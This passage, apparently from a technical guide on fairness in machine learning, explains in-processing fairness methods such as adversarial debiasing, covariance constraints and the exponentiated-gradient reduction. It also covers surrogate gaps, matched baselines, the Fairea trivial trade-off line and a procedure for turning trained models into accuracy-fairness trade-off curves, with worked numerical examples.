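Gradient reversal trains the classifier and the adversary in a single forward and backward pass. An extra layer between the two networks passes the classifier's output to the adversary unchanged, then multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the classifier. The same error signal therefore improves the adversary and changes the classifier to make the attribute harder to recover.

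With a perfect adversary, this would be another penalty method. The lowest loss any adversary could reach is the uncertainty about the attribute minus the mutual information between the score and the attribute. With group shares of 2/3 and 1/3, the uncertainty is 0.637, which is the loss from guessing by the shares alone. Since the uncertainty is constant, the classifier would in effect minimise L plus λ times the mutual information, which depends on the full scores and not just their group averages.

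A real adversary is imperfect, which gives three plausible reasons why the weight controls the result poorly.

- If the adversary has learned little, its gradient is mostly noise, and a larger weight amplifies the noise.
- The classifier can push the adversary's loss above the guessing level by overshooting, so that the group that used to have higher scores now has lower ones. The adversary then has to learn the opposite pattern, and the two networks can go back and forth.
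- The final violation depends on the adversary's size, its learning rate and the stopping point, as well as on λ.

Han and colleagues used gradient reversal to make training more stable, with weights from 0.2 to 4. The points from adversarial debiasing were still scattered across the plot without a consistent trade-off, and raising the weight did not reliably lower the violation. The benchmark does not isolate the cause, but adversarial training is not always unstable. LAFTR, which applies an adversary to an internal representation and also requires that representation to preserve the input, had the most stable violations during training of all the methods tested. A team using plain adversarial debiasing will probably need to train many more models than it plots.

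### Constraints on a surrogate

A constraint method minimises L(θ) subject to R(θ) ≤ ε. The strength setting is the tolerance ε, which is easier to interpret than a weight because it limits an amount of unfairness, but only if R is close to the violation that the team reports.

An influential version, by Zafar and colleagues (2017), limits the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the signed distance d(x) from the decision boundary, which is positive for the people the model selects:

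| (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) d(xᵢ) | ≤ c

where ā is the average of the attribute. For a linear classifier the constraint is convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution. As Yao, Zhou and colleagues show in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), the covariance is proportional to the gap between the groups' average distances. If the attribute takes the values 0 and 1, the factor is p₀p₁. With group shares of 2/3 and 1/3, a limit of c = 0.1 therefore allows the average distances to differ by 0.45. Distances have no fixed unit, so this number does not translate into a gap in selection rates. A practical way to choose the grid is to measure the covariance of the unmitigated baseline and set c to fractions of it.

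FairGBM, which Cruz and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies fairness constraints to gradient-boosted trees. These models add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. FairGBM fits each new tree using a smooth surrogate for the constraint, but it sets the constraint's weight using the actual violation, so the weight keeps rising while the decisions remain outside the tolerance.

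### The exponentiated-gradient reduction

The method of Agarwal and colleagues uses no fairness surrogate. It treats the training algorithm as a black box and calls it repeatedly with different penalties for mistakes, which is why they call it a reduction. For demographic parity, it works as follows.

1. **Write the fairness notion as linear inequalities.** For every group a, the selection rate may exceed the overall rate by at most ε and fall short of it by at most ε. Two groups give four inequalities, and equalized odds gives eight. In general, the method accepts any limit on weighted sums of conditional moments, which are averages over a subset of people such as "group a" or "group a with a positive label". The subset must not depend on the classifier. Because ε limits the deviation from the overall rate, with group shares of 2/3 and 1/3 a tolerance of 0.10 allows a gap between the groups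 of 0.15.

2. **Allow randomised classifiers.** A randomised classifier Q draws one of several models at random for each prediction. Its error and its selection rates are weighted averages of those of its models, so they are linear in the weights. This turns a hard search over single models into a convex problem.

3. **Form the Lagrangian.** If vₖ(Q) is the amount that inequality k limits, and λₖ ≥ 0 is a multiplier (a price per unit of violation), then

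   L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ (vₖ(Q) − ε)

4. **Treat it as a game between two players.** One player chooses Q to make L small, and the other chooses the multipliers to make it large. At equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its choice, Q has the lowest error that the constraints allow. For computational reasons, the multipliers may sum to at most a fixed bound B.

5. **Retrain with new costs.** For given multipliers, the best reply of the first player is a single model, which the training algorithm finds by minimising the total cost. Predicting 0 for person i costs 1 if the true label is 1, and nothing otherwise. Predicting 1 costs 1 if the true label is 0, plus an adjustment for the person's group:

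   δₐ = λₐ / pₐ − Σ_b λ_b

   where pₐ is the group's share and λₐ is the multiplier against selecting group a too often minus the multiplier against selecting it too rarely.

6. **Update the multipliers.** Each inequality has a running total θₖ, which starts at zero and grows by η(vₖ − ε) in each round, where η is a step size. The new multipliers are

   λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ))

The exponential quickly shifts weight towards the inequalities that recent models violated most. In the first round, all multipliers are equal and the adjustments cancel, so the first model is the unmitigated baseline.

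7. **Stop and average.** The algorithm ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing the average of its choices so far. The output is a randomised classifier that draws each of the trained models with equal probability.

Tracing a curve requires repeating the whole procedure for a series of tolerances. Agarwal and colleagues used values between 0.001 and 0.1.

The method guarantees that, on the training data, the violation exceeds the tolerance by at most (1 + 2ν)/B and the error exceeds the best possible by at most 2ν. The guarantee for new data includes an additional term, which for each group typically shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups. The bound on computing time is very pessimistic. With two groups, B = 100 and ν = 0.05, it is about 100 million rounds, whereas Fairlearn's implementation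 stops after 50 by default.

The guarantee also assumes that the training algorithm finds the model with the lowest weighted error. In practice, logistic regression and boosted trees minimise a smooth loss instead. The reduction therefore usually still relies on a surrogate for accuracy, although it removes the one for fairness.

### From costs to thresholds

With two groups, the adjustments always satisfy

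p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ = 0

Suppose group 1 makes up 2/3 of the people and group 2 makes up 1/3. If the algorithm adds 0.1 to the cost of a positive prediction in group 1, it must subtract 0.2 in group 2, because 2/3 × 0.1 = 1/3 × 0.2. This happens, for example, when group 1's multiplier is 0.2 and group 2's is zero.

Now take a person whose calibrated probability of a positive label is q, meaning that a share q of all people with this score really are positive. Predicting 0 has an expected cost of q. Predicting 1 has an expected cost of (1 − q) + δ. The positive prediction is cheaper when

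q > (1 + δ) / 2

The threshold therefore moves from 0.5 to 0.55 in group 1 and to 0.40 in group 2.

The training algorithm does not have to know anything about thresholds. It receives the same labels with new weights, each equal to the difference between the costs of the two predictions:

| | Weight if truly positive | Weight if truly negative | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated baseline | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
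| Group 1 (2/3 of people) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Group 2 (1/3 of people) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

When the adjustment is above 1 or below -1, one of the weights would be negative, so the method flips the label and uses the weight's absolute value.

The calculation assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. If it does not receive the sensitive attribute, it can only respond to what the other features reveal. Let r(x) be the probability that a person with features x belongs to group 1. The expected adjustment is 0.1r(x) − 0.2(1 − r(x)), and the threshold becomes

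0.40 + 0.15 r(x)

Someone whose features clearly indicate group 1 faces a threshold of 0.55, and someone whose features clearly indicate group 2 faces 0.40. If the features give no information about group, r(x) is 2/3 and the threshold stays at 0.50. A method can therefore imitate group-specific cutoffs without using the attribute at prediction time, but a member of group 2 whose features are typical of group 1 faces the higher threshold.

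### Random mixtures and grid search

The invented bank shows why the reduction needs randomisation. It has as many men as women, so adding δ to the cost of approving a man subtracts δ from the cost of approving a woman. Below δ = 0.2, the men's threshold stays under 0.6 and the decisions don't change. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the bank refuses every man in the middle band, and the violation falls from 0.30 to zero. No value of δ in this range makes a violation of 0.15 the unique best choice. The reduction reaches 0.15 by choosing between the two rules at random with equal probability, which approves 65% of men and has an error of 27.5%. Two men with identical applications can then receive different answers, which a lender may find hard to defend.

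Where this is unacceptable, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search. It trains one model for each of a series of fixed adjustments, instead of solving the game, and keeps the models with the best combinations of error and violation. Each model always gives the same answer for the same input. On the bank's data, the search would return only the two end points.

The grid also grows quickly with the number of groups. Demographic parity needs one dimension for two groups and three for four groups, and equalized odds needs two and six. With 20 values in each dimension, going from two groups to four raises the number of training runs from 20 to 8,000 for demographic parity and from 400 to 64 million for equalized odds.

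*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the reduction to problems with more than two classes. For example, a school might predict low, medium or high performance, with no single favourable outcome. In this extension, demographic parity requires every group to receive each label at the same rate, and equalized odds requires this separately among people with each true label. With two groups and three labels, demographic parity takes 12 inequalities and equalized odds takes 36.

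Their algorithm can also enforce several fairness notions at once by combining the inequalities, each with its own tolerance, into one system. In their tests on ten datasets, it improved fairness by up to 92%. With several tolerances, the settings no longer lie along a single line. To draw a trade-off curve, one can tie the tolerances together, or fix all but one and state the fixed values. If the notions conflict, some combinations of tolerances allow only poor classifiers or none at all.

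### When the surrogate reaches zero and the violation does not

A model can satisfy a surrogate constraint perfectly and still be very unfair. Suppose each of two groups has ten applicants. In group 1, nine are just above the decision boundary, at a distance of 0.5, and one is far below it, at −4.5. In group 2, nine are at −0.5 and one is at 4.5. The average distance is zero in both groups, so the covariance is also zero, but the model selects nine people from group 1 and one from group 2.

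The next table replaces the decision with different functions of the distance d and compares the group averages.

| Function | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid: 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Steep sigmoid: 1 / (1 + exp(−10d)) | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Actual decision | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Yao and colleagues call the difference between the actual violation and its surrogate the surrogate-fairness gap. When the surrogate is unbounded, points far from the boundary cause much of this gap, since one extreme score can cancel many ordinary ones. With linear classifiers, they found that over 5% of the points in Adult and COMPAS were unusually far from the boundary, but fewer than 1% in Bank, and nearly all of these had positive predictions.

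They propose a sigmoid with adjustable steepness. It stays between 0 and 1, so one person cannot outweigh many others. If it is within γ of the actual decision for every person in the training data, the true gap on that data can exceed the surrogate gap by at most 2γ. In their experiments on the three datasets, it gave smaller violations than the unbounded surrogates, and its results varied less between runs. But a steeper sigmoid makes training harder. At a distance of 0.5 from the decision boundary, the slope of the ordinary sigmoid is 0.24. The slope falls to 0.07 at a steepness of 10 and is practically zero at 50, which brings back the original problem of training having no direction to follow.

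They also propose a correction that works with any surrogate. It multiplies one group's values by a factor and recalculates this factor during training to close the surrogate-fairness gap. The correction helped the unbounded surrogates but sometimes made the bounded ones slightly less fair.

A second weakness of the covariance constraint is that it does not depend on the decision threshold. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives an equivalent constraint and points out that the threshold does not appear in it. Moving the threshold changes every distance by the same amount, which cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, but it can change the selection rates a lot. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020), Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg use a small invented dataset to show two parallel decision boundaries with the same covariance but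 different fairness violations.

Lohaus and colleagues also found that the tolerance can lose its effect. They trained a flexible classifier on 1,000 people from Adult, varying the tolerance and the strength of regularisation, a separate penalty that keeps a model simple. With weak regularisation, changing the tolerance did not affect the measured violation. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by moving a few people far from the boundary while leaving almost all decisions as they were. With stronger regularisation, a tighter tolerance reduced the violation. A curve from such a method may therefore mainly reflect how the team chose the regularisation.

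Other surrogates follow the decision more closely but create different difficulties. One, described in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020), replaces the decision with min(0, d). This gives everyone above the boundary the same value, but the constraint is no longer convex, so a solver may miss the best solution. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses nonconvex surrogates despite this difficulty because they approximate the decision more closely.

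*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) keeps the problem convex and uses the surrogate to derive lower and upper bounds on the real violation. These bounds can be too loose to be useful. Lohaus and colleagues tested a constraint of this type on their synthetic dataset and found that no classifier satisfied it when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in both directions. A gap in selection rates cannot exceed 1, so the constraint provided no useful guarantee.

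SearchFair adds a convex surrogate for the fairness gap to the loss without taking its absolute value, so a large enough weight on the surrogate makes the classifier favour the other group. Under mild conditions, the real gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight between the two extremes gives a gap of exactly zero. SearchFair approaches that weight by halving the range of weights ten times, guided by the actual gap on the training data rather than the surrogate's value. The same search could target a gap of 0.05 or 0.10, which would let a team space the points of its curve evenly. Each point would take about ten training runs.

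Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with two linear surrogates on six datasets, with every method set to reach zero fairness violation. SearchFair came close to zero each time, as did a method that works with non-convex constraints, but the linear surrogates often did not. On the Dutch census data, the surrogates worked with a linear model but failed with a flexible one. Reaching zero was not always useful, because on Adult every method that achieved demographic parity gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

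Even a model that satisfies the real constraint in training can violate it on new people. *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that, for neural networks trained on CelebA, the difference between training and test data was more than ten times larger for equalized odds than for the error rate. For every run, a team should record the surrogate violation and the actual violation on the training data, and the actual violation on held-out data. If the first two differ, the surrogate is a poor approximation of the constraint, and if the last two differ, the model has overfitted or the groups are too small.

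### Many points from one run

Multi-objective methods treat the loss and the violation as separate goals and look for a set of models that do not dominate one another, without needing a grid of weights. For example, Liu and Vicente's PF-SMG minimises the loss of a logistic regression together with a smooth approximation of the gap in selection rates.

At each step, a method of this type calculates the gradient g₁ of the loss and the gradient g₂ of the fairness surrogate. It then combines them as

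g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂

with α between 0 and 1 chosen to make g as short as possible. Unless g is zero, a small enough step against it reduces both quantities. If g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (0, 1), for instance, α is 0.5 and the step lowers both equally. When g is zero, the goals conflict directly, and no small step improves both.

This procedure alone would find only one model. PF-SMG therefore keeps a list of models, makes slightly altered copies, improves each with a few such steps, and deletes the dominated ones. As this repeats, the list spreads along the frontier. When Wilms and Heitz ran it on Adult, with 5,000 people for training, the points were somewhat scattered but still indicated the shape of a curve. A team has less control over where these points lie than when it sets a tolerance, and the remaining models all come from one run with one set of training data. Another way to reduce the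 number of runs is to train a single model that takes the penalty weight as an extra input.

"Multi-objective" can also refer to a different pair of axes. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, treat each group's loss as a separate objective. They call a model efficient if no other model reduces one group's loss without increasing another's. They trained logistic regressions with a fairness penalty to predict employment from US census data, increasing the penalty's weight step by step. On all three samples, the models moved well away from the efficient set, so a different model could have reduced the loss for one sex without increasing it for the other.

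A point can be on the frontier of error against violation and still be inefficient in this sense. When the invented bank refuses all middle-band men, it reaches the lowest error possible at zero violation. The error rate for men rises from 23% to 29%, while the rate for women stays at 29%, so the accuracy-only rule dominates the fair one on group errors. BADR, the method of Tanji and colleagues, excludes such solutions. It trains the model on a weighted sum of the group losses and adjusts the group weights to make the chosen violation as small as possible among efficient models. That violation may still be well above zero.

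## Why the curve starts at the unmitigated baseline

Most in-processing methods include ordinary training as a special case. A penalty method trains the unmitigated baseline when its penalty weight is zero, because the fairness term drops out of the objective. A constraint method does the same when its tolerance is looser than the baseline's violation, because the most accurate model already satisfies the constraint. The curve should therefore start at the baseline, and the accuracy given up for fairness at any later point is the increase in error over the baseline.

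Consider a model that predicts who has a high income, in a population where a quarter of people do. The baseline, trained for accuracy alone, has an error of 0.150 and a gap of 0.180 between the selection rates of men and women. A tolerance of 0.20 on this gap leaves the baseline in place, while a tolerance of 0.10 excludes it, so the method must find another model. The tolerance has to use the same formula as the plot. The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues limits each group's deviation from the overall selection rate instead of the gap between groups. If men make up two thirds of the data, the baseline's largest deviation is only 0.12, so any tolerance above that leaves the baseline in place.

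### How far the guarantee goes

A tighter fairness tolerance removes models that training could otherwise choose, so the lowest achievable loss can stay the same or rise, but it cannot fall. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai, Lu and Wang, 2026) uses this argument to cap the accuracy of any fair model at that of ordinary training. The cap also applies to randomised classifiers, because their average error cannot be lower than the error of the best model in the mix.

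For penalties the argument takes one more step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the best parameters at two weights, λ₁ < λ₂. Since each is the best at its own weight,

L(θ₁) + λ₁R(θ₁) ≤ L(θ₂) + λ₁R(θ₂)

L(θ₂) + λ₂R(θ₂) ≤ L(θ₁) + λ₂R(θ₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the losses gives

(λ₂ − λ₁)(R(θ₂) − R(θ₁)) ≤ 0

so the larger weight cannot give a larger R. The first line then implies that it cannot give a smaller L either. Starting from λ₁ = 0, the loss can only stay level or rise.

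The guarantee applies to the loss and the surrogate in the objective, measured on the training data at the exact minimum. A trade-off curve usually shows the error on test data of whatever models the optimiser reached. The guarantee can fail because the curve uses a different measure, different data, or models that aren't at the exact minimum.

First, training minimises log loss but the curve plots error, so a fairness constraint can raise the loss and still lower the error. Suppose a model scores three people who are all truly positive. The baseline gives them 0.90, 0.90 and 0.45, for an average log loss (the negative logarithm of the score for the true label) of 0.34, and at a threshold of 0.5 it gets the third person wrong. A fairer model gives them 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55. Its log loss is worse, at 0.54, but it classifies all three correctly.

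The second cause is optimisation. A neural network can settle on different solutions from different random starts, and a penalty changes the path training takes, so the penalised run sometimes ends at a lower loss than the baseline. In the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, more computation can make the optimisation errors arbitrarily small but does not reduce the error due to finite data.

Finite data is also why the guarantee does not carry over to test data. Chai and colleagues still use the baseline's accuracy as an upper limit on test data, estimating it over several random initialisations. They also cap each group's accuracy at that of the better of two models, one trained on everybody and one trained on that group alone. These caps are reasonable approximations, but models sometimes exceed them.

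### What makes a baseline valid

The distance between the baseline and the curve measures the accuracy lost to fairness only if nothing else differs between them. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) identify the use of different base models as one of two common errors in earlier comparisons of fairness methods. A team should match at least the following:

| What to match | In practice | Effect of a mismatch |
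|---|---|---|
| Model class | Same type and size of model, same pretrained weights | Boosted trees with a constraint can beat plain logistic regression just because trees fit the data better |
| Features | Same inputs, including or excluding the sensitive attribute | One model has more information |
| Preprocessing | Same data splits, encoding, scaling, augmentation and handling of missing values | Gains from better data look like gains from the method |
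| Tuning budget | Same number of configurations, similar computing time, same selection rule | The best of many attempts beats the best of a few |
| Stopping rule | Same criterion on the same validation data | One model is undertrained or overfitted |

The baseline and the fair classifiers should have the same access to the sensitive attribute, which is easy to overlook. Agarwal and colleagues included it in the features for every method so that group-specific thresholds, which need it at prediction time, would not have more information than the other methods. Where a lender may not use the attribute at prediction time, a fair comparison leaves it out of every model's features. A team that still wants to include a method that needs the attribute can plot two baselines, one with it and one without.

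Equal tuning is the requirement that takes the most compute. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used over 10,000 GPU hours to compare 13 methods with an unmitigated baseline on seven image datasets. For each method and dataset, they searched separately over the optimiser, the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the method's own settings. The choice of optimiser and the use of pretrained weights consistently affected both accuracy and fairness, while batch size and network depth mattered less. The SGD optimiser was a better choice than Adam on CelebA but a worse one on a dataset of skin conditions, so a team that uses the same optimiser everywhere favours the methods that suit it.

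After this tuning, many of the methods did not reliably beat the baseline. This finding supports careful tuning, but Tan and colleagues use a stricter test than a trade-off curve. They first look for a model that is more accurate for both groups, and accept a compromise only if they find none. On CelebA, gap regularisation lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6% and raised their demographic parity score (higher is fairer) from 67 to 76. This result counts against the method under their test, but it would be an ordinary point on a trade-off curve.

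They also choose their baseline in an unusual way. They find the best accuracy that any candidate achieves for each group, then select the candidate whose accuracies are closest to those two values. This makes the comparison demanding, but the selection already takes fairness into account. To start a trade-off curve, the team should select the baseline on validation error alone.

Many studies do much less tuning. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 17 methods with logistic regression, support vector machine and random forest baselines. Following earlier work, they used scikit-learn's default settings for these baselines. They repeated every run 50 times on new random splits and compared the averages. Averaging reduces the effect of lucky splits, but it doesn't correct for poor baseline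 settings.

### When a curve misses its baseline

Suppose the unmitigated baseline has an error of 0.150 and a violation of 0.180, and a method's loosest setting has an error of 0.165 and a violation of 0.175. The method has added 0.015 to the error while barely reducing the violation. If it later reaches a violation of 0.060 at an error of 0.185, fairness appears to add 0.035 to the error, but over 40% of that increase was already present at the loosest setting. Subtracting 0.015 from the error at every setting would not be a safe correction, because a limitation such as a smaller network may raise the error more at some settings than at others.

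To find the cause, the team should run the method's own code at zero strength, with the same data splits and random seeds as the baseline. Zero strength means a penalty weight of zero, or a tolerance of 1 if the constraint limits a gap in rates, because no such gap can exceed 1.

| Error at zero strength | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| About the same as the baseline | The grid of settings starts too high | Add weaker settings |
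| Higher than the baseline | The method's code differs in some other way, or its optimiser stops too soon | Replace its components with the baseline's, one at a time |
| Lower than the baseline | The baseline has worse tuning, less training or less information | Retrain the baseline with the method's pipeline |

"About the same" means within the variation between seeds, so both models need several runs. If the zero-strength run has a higher error, the cause is usually an ordinary implementation difference. The method's library may rescale the features, drop incomplete records, or use its own small network instead of the team's baseline network. Some libraries also stop training when the combined objective stops improving, which can be too early for the prediction loss.

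The reduction's stopping tolerance ν is another possible cause, since it allows an excess training error of 2ν. With ν = 0.01, a run with a very loose fairness tolerance could have an error of 0.170 where the baseline has 0.150, even if the code is correct. Lowering ν and allowing more rounds would fix this.

Some methods still differ from ordinary training when their main strength setting is zero. LAFTR, for example, still trains its representation to preserve the input when its adversary is off, so the team has to switch off the reconstruction term too. If a method has no strength setting, unprocessing (resetting the trained model's group thresholds to maximise accuracy) gives a substitute for the unmitigated baseline.

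### Fair models that beat the baseline

On US census data, Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods had higher test accuracy than unconstrained boosted trees. They suggest computing time as one possible reason, because the exponentiated-gradient reduction took about ten times as long to train as the boosted trees it was built on. They also cite research by others in which fairness constraints improved learning from noisy labels, or may have helped a model perform better on data unlike its training data.

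Fair versions may also have produced the most accurate model on some datasets partly because there were more of them. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 models with random settings for each of 20 algorithms. Six of these algorithms used boosted trees, one without a fairness method and five with one, so there were 50 plain boosted-tree models and 250 fair ones. If all six algorithms were equally good, the plain one would produce the most accurate model one time in six. It did so on two of the five census datasets when Cruz and Hardt reset every model's thresholds for accuracy and compared the models on validation data. The fair versions' wins on the other three are therefore weak evidence that a fairness method improves accuracy.

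A penalty can also act as regularisation, lowering test error if it stops a model from relying on features that predict the label only by chance in the training sample. Ordinary regularisation might have the same effect, and a well-tuned baseline would already include it.

Data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images, can improve fairness as well as accuracy. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, an augmentation method called RandAugment, which has no fairness term, improved accuracy or AUC on all seven datasets. Fairness improved less consistently than they say. The demographic parity score improved on five datasets and the equalized odds score on four, while the gap in accuracy between groups narrowed on only two. A fairness method that includes augmentation should be compared with a baseline that also includes it.

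To measure how a fairness constraint affects accuracy, one has to remove the constraint and keep everything else the same. Otherwise, a fair model can show a real gain over the baseline even though the constraint reduces accuracy. For example, a fair model might have an error of 0.145 and a violation of 0.100, while the baseline has 0.150 and 0.180. The team then runs the same method at zero strength, with the same extra training time and regularisation, and gets 0.138 and 0.185. The constraint therefore raised the error by 0.007, and the fair model was more accurate than the baseline only because the baseline was weak.

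A flat frontier can mislead in a similar way. Chai and colleagues used the caps described above to calculate an upper limit on accuracy at each level of violation. For equalized odds, the limit was almost flat on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, and they conclude that this trade-off is not inherent. But they only looked for true positive and true negative rates consistent with the caps, and did not check that any classifier can achieve those rates. Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of the other are truly positive, and their accuracies are capped at 90% and 80%. A true positive rate of 0.5 and a true negative rate of 1 in both groups would reach both caps and satisfy equalized odds, so the limit would be completely flat. A model would then have to find half of the positives with no false positives, which few real models can do.

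### The trivial trade-off line

Anyone can reduce a violation by making a model worse for everybody. In the income example, the rule that always predicts "no" has an error of 0.250, the share of people with a high income, and a violation of zero. Now take the baseline and replace a randomly chosen share m of its predictions with "no". Each group's selection rate shrinks by the factor 1 − m, and so does the gap between them:

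violation = 0.180 × (1 − m)

error = 0.150 + 0.100 × m

| Share replaced | Error | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| One third | 0.183 | 0.120 |
| Two thirds | 0.217 | 0.060 |
| All (constant prediction) | 0.250 | 0 |

These points lie on a straight line, and reaching them requires no fairness method and no knowledge of anyone's group. A method that reaches a violation of 0.060 with an error above 0.217 is less accurate than random overwriting at the same violation.

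*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a benchmark. As Chen and colleagues describe it, Fairea replaces a random 10% of the original model's predictions with the majority class of the data, then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%. The line connects the original model to these ten altered versions. In their own study, Chen and colleagues trained the original model 50 times, repeated the replacement 50 times for each trained model and each percentage, and averaged the results.

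Descriptions of the replacement label vary. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy* (2023) mentions only "other labels", while maxhort's *Fairea* repository, which holds the code and results of the original paper, includes runs that replace predictions with all zeros, all ones or random labels. The choice of label determines where the line ends. In the income example, replacing every prediction with "no" gives an error of 0.25, random labels give 0.50, and "yes" for everyone gives 0.75. All three have zero violation on average, so the majority class, which has the lowest error, gives the baseline that is hardest to beat.

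Fairea then sorts methods into five regions by their position relative to the original model and the line. The last column gives invented results for the income example.

| Region | Compared with the original model | Example (error, violation) |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | More accurate and less biased | 0.145, 0.120 |
| Good trade-off | Less accurate and less biased, better than the line | 0.170, 0.060 |
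| Poor trade-off | Less accurate and less biased, worse than the line | 0.225, 0.060 |
| Inverted trade-off | More accurate and more biased | 0.140, 0.200 |
| Lose-lose | Less accurate and more biased | 0.160, 0.200 |

It also scores methods with a good trade-off by the area enclosed by the line and the vertical and horizontal segments from the method's point to it. The point (0.170, 0.060) has 0.047 less error than the line at the same violation, and 0.084 less violation at the same error. The enclosed triangle therefore has an area of about 0.002, before any rescaling of the axes.

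Methods often fail to clear this bar. Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and found that 15% of cases were worse than the line and another 34% were both less accurate and more biased than the original model. In the larger study by Chen and colleagues, 25% of cases got worse on both accuracy and fairness. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* that their pre-processing method beat the Fairea baseline in 79.9% of cases, about three percentage points more than earlier methods, so it still fell short in about one case in five. A method that includes ordinary training as a special case can always avoid the lose-lose region on its training data, because setting its fairness strength to zero returns the baseline. If such a method lands there on test data, the team should suspect its settings or a fairness gain that did not carry over to new people.

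The line does not work with every measure. Chen and colleagues used it with only five of their 11 performance measures, including accuracy and the average recall over both classes. It can fail with measures for a single class. Recall on the majority class, for example, rises as more predictions become that class, so overwriting seems to improve both performance and fairness. The line also has a problem with ratio-based violations. In the income example, replacing predictions with "no" shrinks both selection rates by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same until every prediction is "no" and the ratio becomes undefined.

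Some targets leave no room above the line. Suppose a model must satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together, and the groups have different shares of positives, α₀ and α₁. Equalized odds gives both groups the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F, and demographic parity then requires

α₀T + (1 − α₀)F = α₁T + (1 − α₁)F

which simplifies to (α₀ − α₁)(T − F) = 0. Since the shares differ, T must equal F, so the predictions carry no information about the label. Chai and colleagues prove from this conflict that the best such classifier is only as accurate as a constant prediction. In the income example, a method that met both notions exactly could not have an error below 0.250, which is where the trivial line ends.

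A method can also land on the line because no method could do better with the same inputs. The invented bank's accuracy-only rule has an error of 26% and a violation of 0.30, and the constant prediction, which approves everyone, has an error of 40%. Randomly overwriting half of the decisions with approvals gives an error of 33% and a violation of 0.15. The best rule at that violation has the same error if the bank may use only the income band and not the applicant's sex. The accuracy-only rule already approves everyone above the bottom band, so both policies change it only by approving half of that band. Without the applicant's sex, no method could beat random overwriting on this data.

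## Turning trained models into a curve

A sweep over strength settings can leave a team with hundreds of trained models per method, of which perhaps ten end up on the plot. Two teams starting from the same models can draw different curves, and even disagree about which method is better, because they keep different models or connect them differently.

### The procedure

The following steps work for any in-processing method that has a strength setting.

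1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, and use the same split for every method.
2. Train the unmitigated baseline and measure its violation on the validation data. The curve should cover the range from there down to zero.
3. Run a coarse grid of strength settings, look at the violations the models reach, and add settings where those violations are far apart.
4. At each setting, tune the ordinary hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the size of the model, with the same budget for every method.
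5. Pool all of a method's models and keep those that no other model in the pool dominates on the validation data.
6. Run the kept models on the test data once, and report every one of them.
7. Repeat with new random seeds and average the curves at fixed levels of violation.

Splitting the data needs more care than in ordinary machine learning, because the precision of a measured fairness violation depends on the size of the smallest group. If 5% of a validation set of 2,000 people belong to that group, its selection rate is computed from 100 people, and one changed decision moves it by a percentage point. Equal opportunity counts only the group's truly positive members. If a quarter of the group is positive, the rate is computed from 25 people, and one changed decision moves it by four percentage points.

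In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) build fair classifiers on top of the predictions of large language models. On Adult, they used 2,000 people for training, another 2,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. They kept the training set small partly to imitate applications with little data, but a large test set is useful in any case because it makes the reported fairness violations more precise.

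Training data cannot replace the validation set. In one set of experiments by Tanji and colleagues, all the methods were less fair on test data than on training data. Some teams refit their chosen configurations on the training and validation data together to use every record. This is risky for a fairness curve because refitting creates new models whose violations nobody has checked.

### Covering the range of violations

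A team cannot predict a trained model's fairness violation from its penalty weight. In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) note that people usually rerun a method with many hyperparameter settings, hoping the results land at different points. They did this with FairGBM on three datasets, using the ranges its developers had recommended, and none of the models had a gap in selection rates above 0.2. They consider this a failure to cover the full range. The missing range hardly matters on Adult, because the curve starts at the baseline, whose gap between the sexes averaged about 0.17 in the FFB benchmark.

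A short pilot can help the team choose penalty weights. In the income example, where the baseline's violation is 0.180, suppose weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 give validation violations of 0.179, 0.172, 0.085, 0.004 and 0. Almost all of the change happens between 0.1 and 10, so the team should choose its remaining weights from that range. A reasonable target is to leave no gap wider than 0.02 or 0.03 between neighbouring violations, which takes about six to nine models here.

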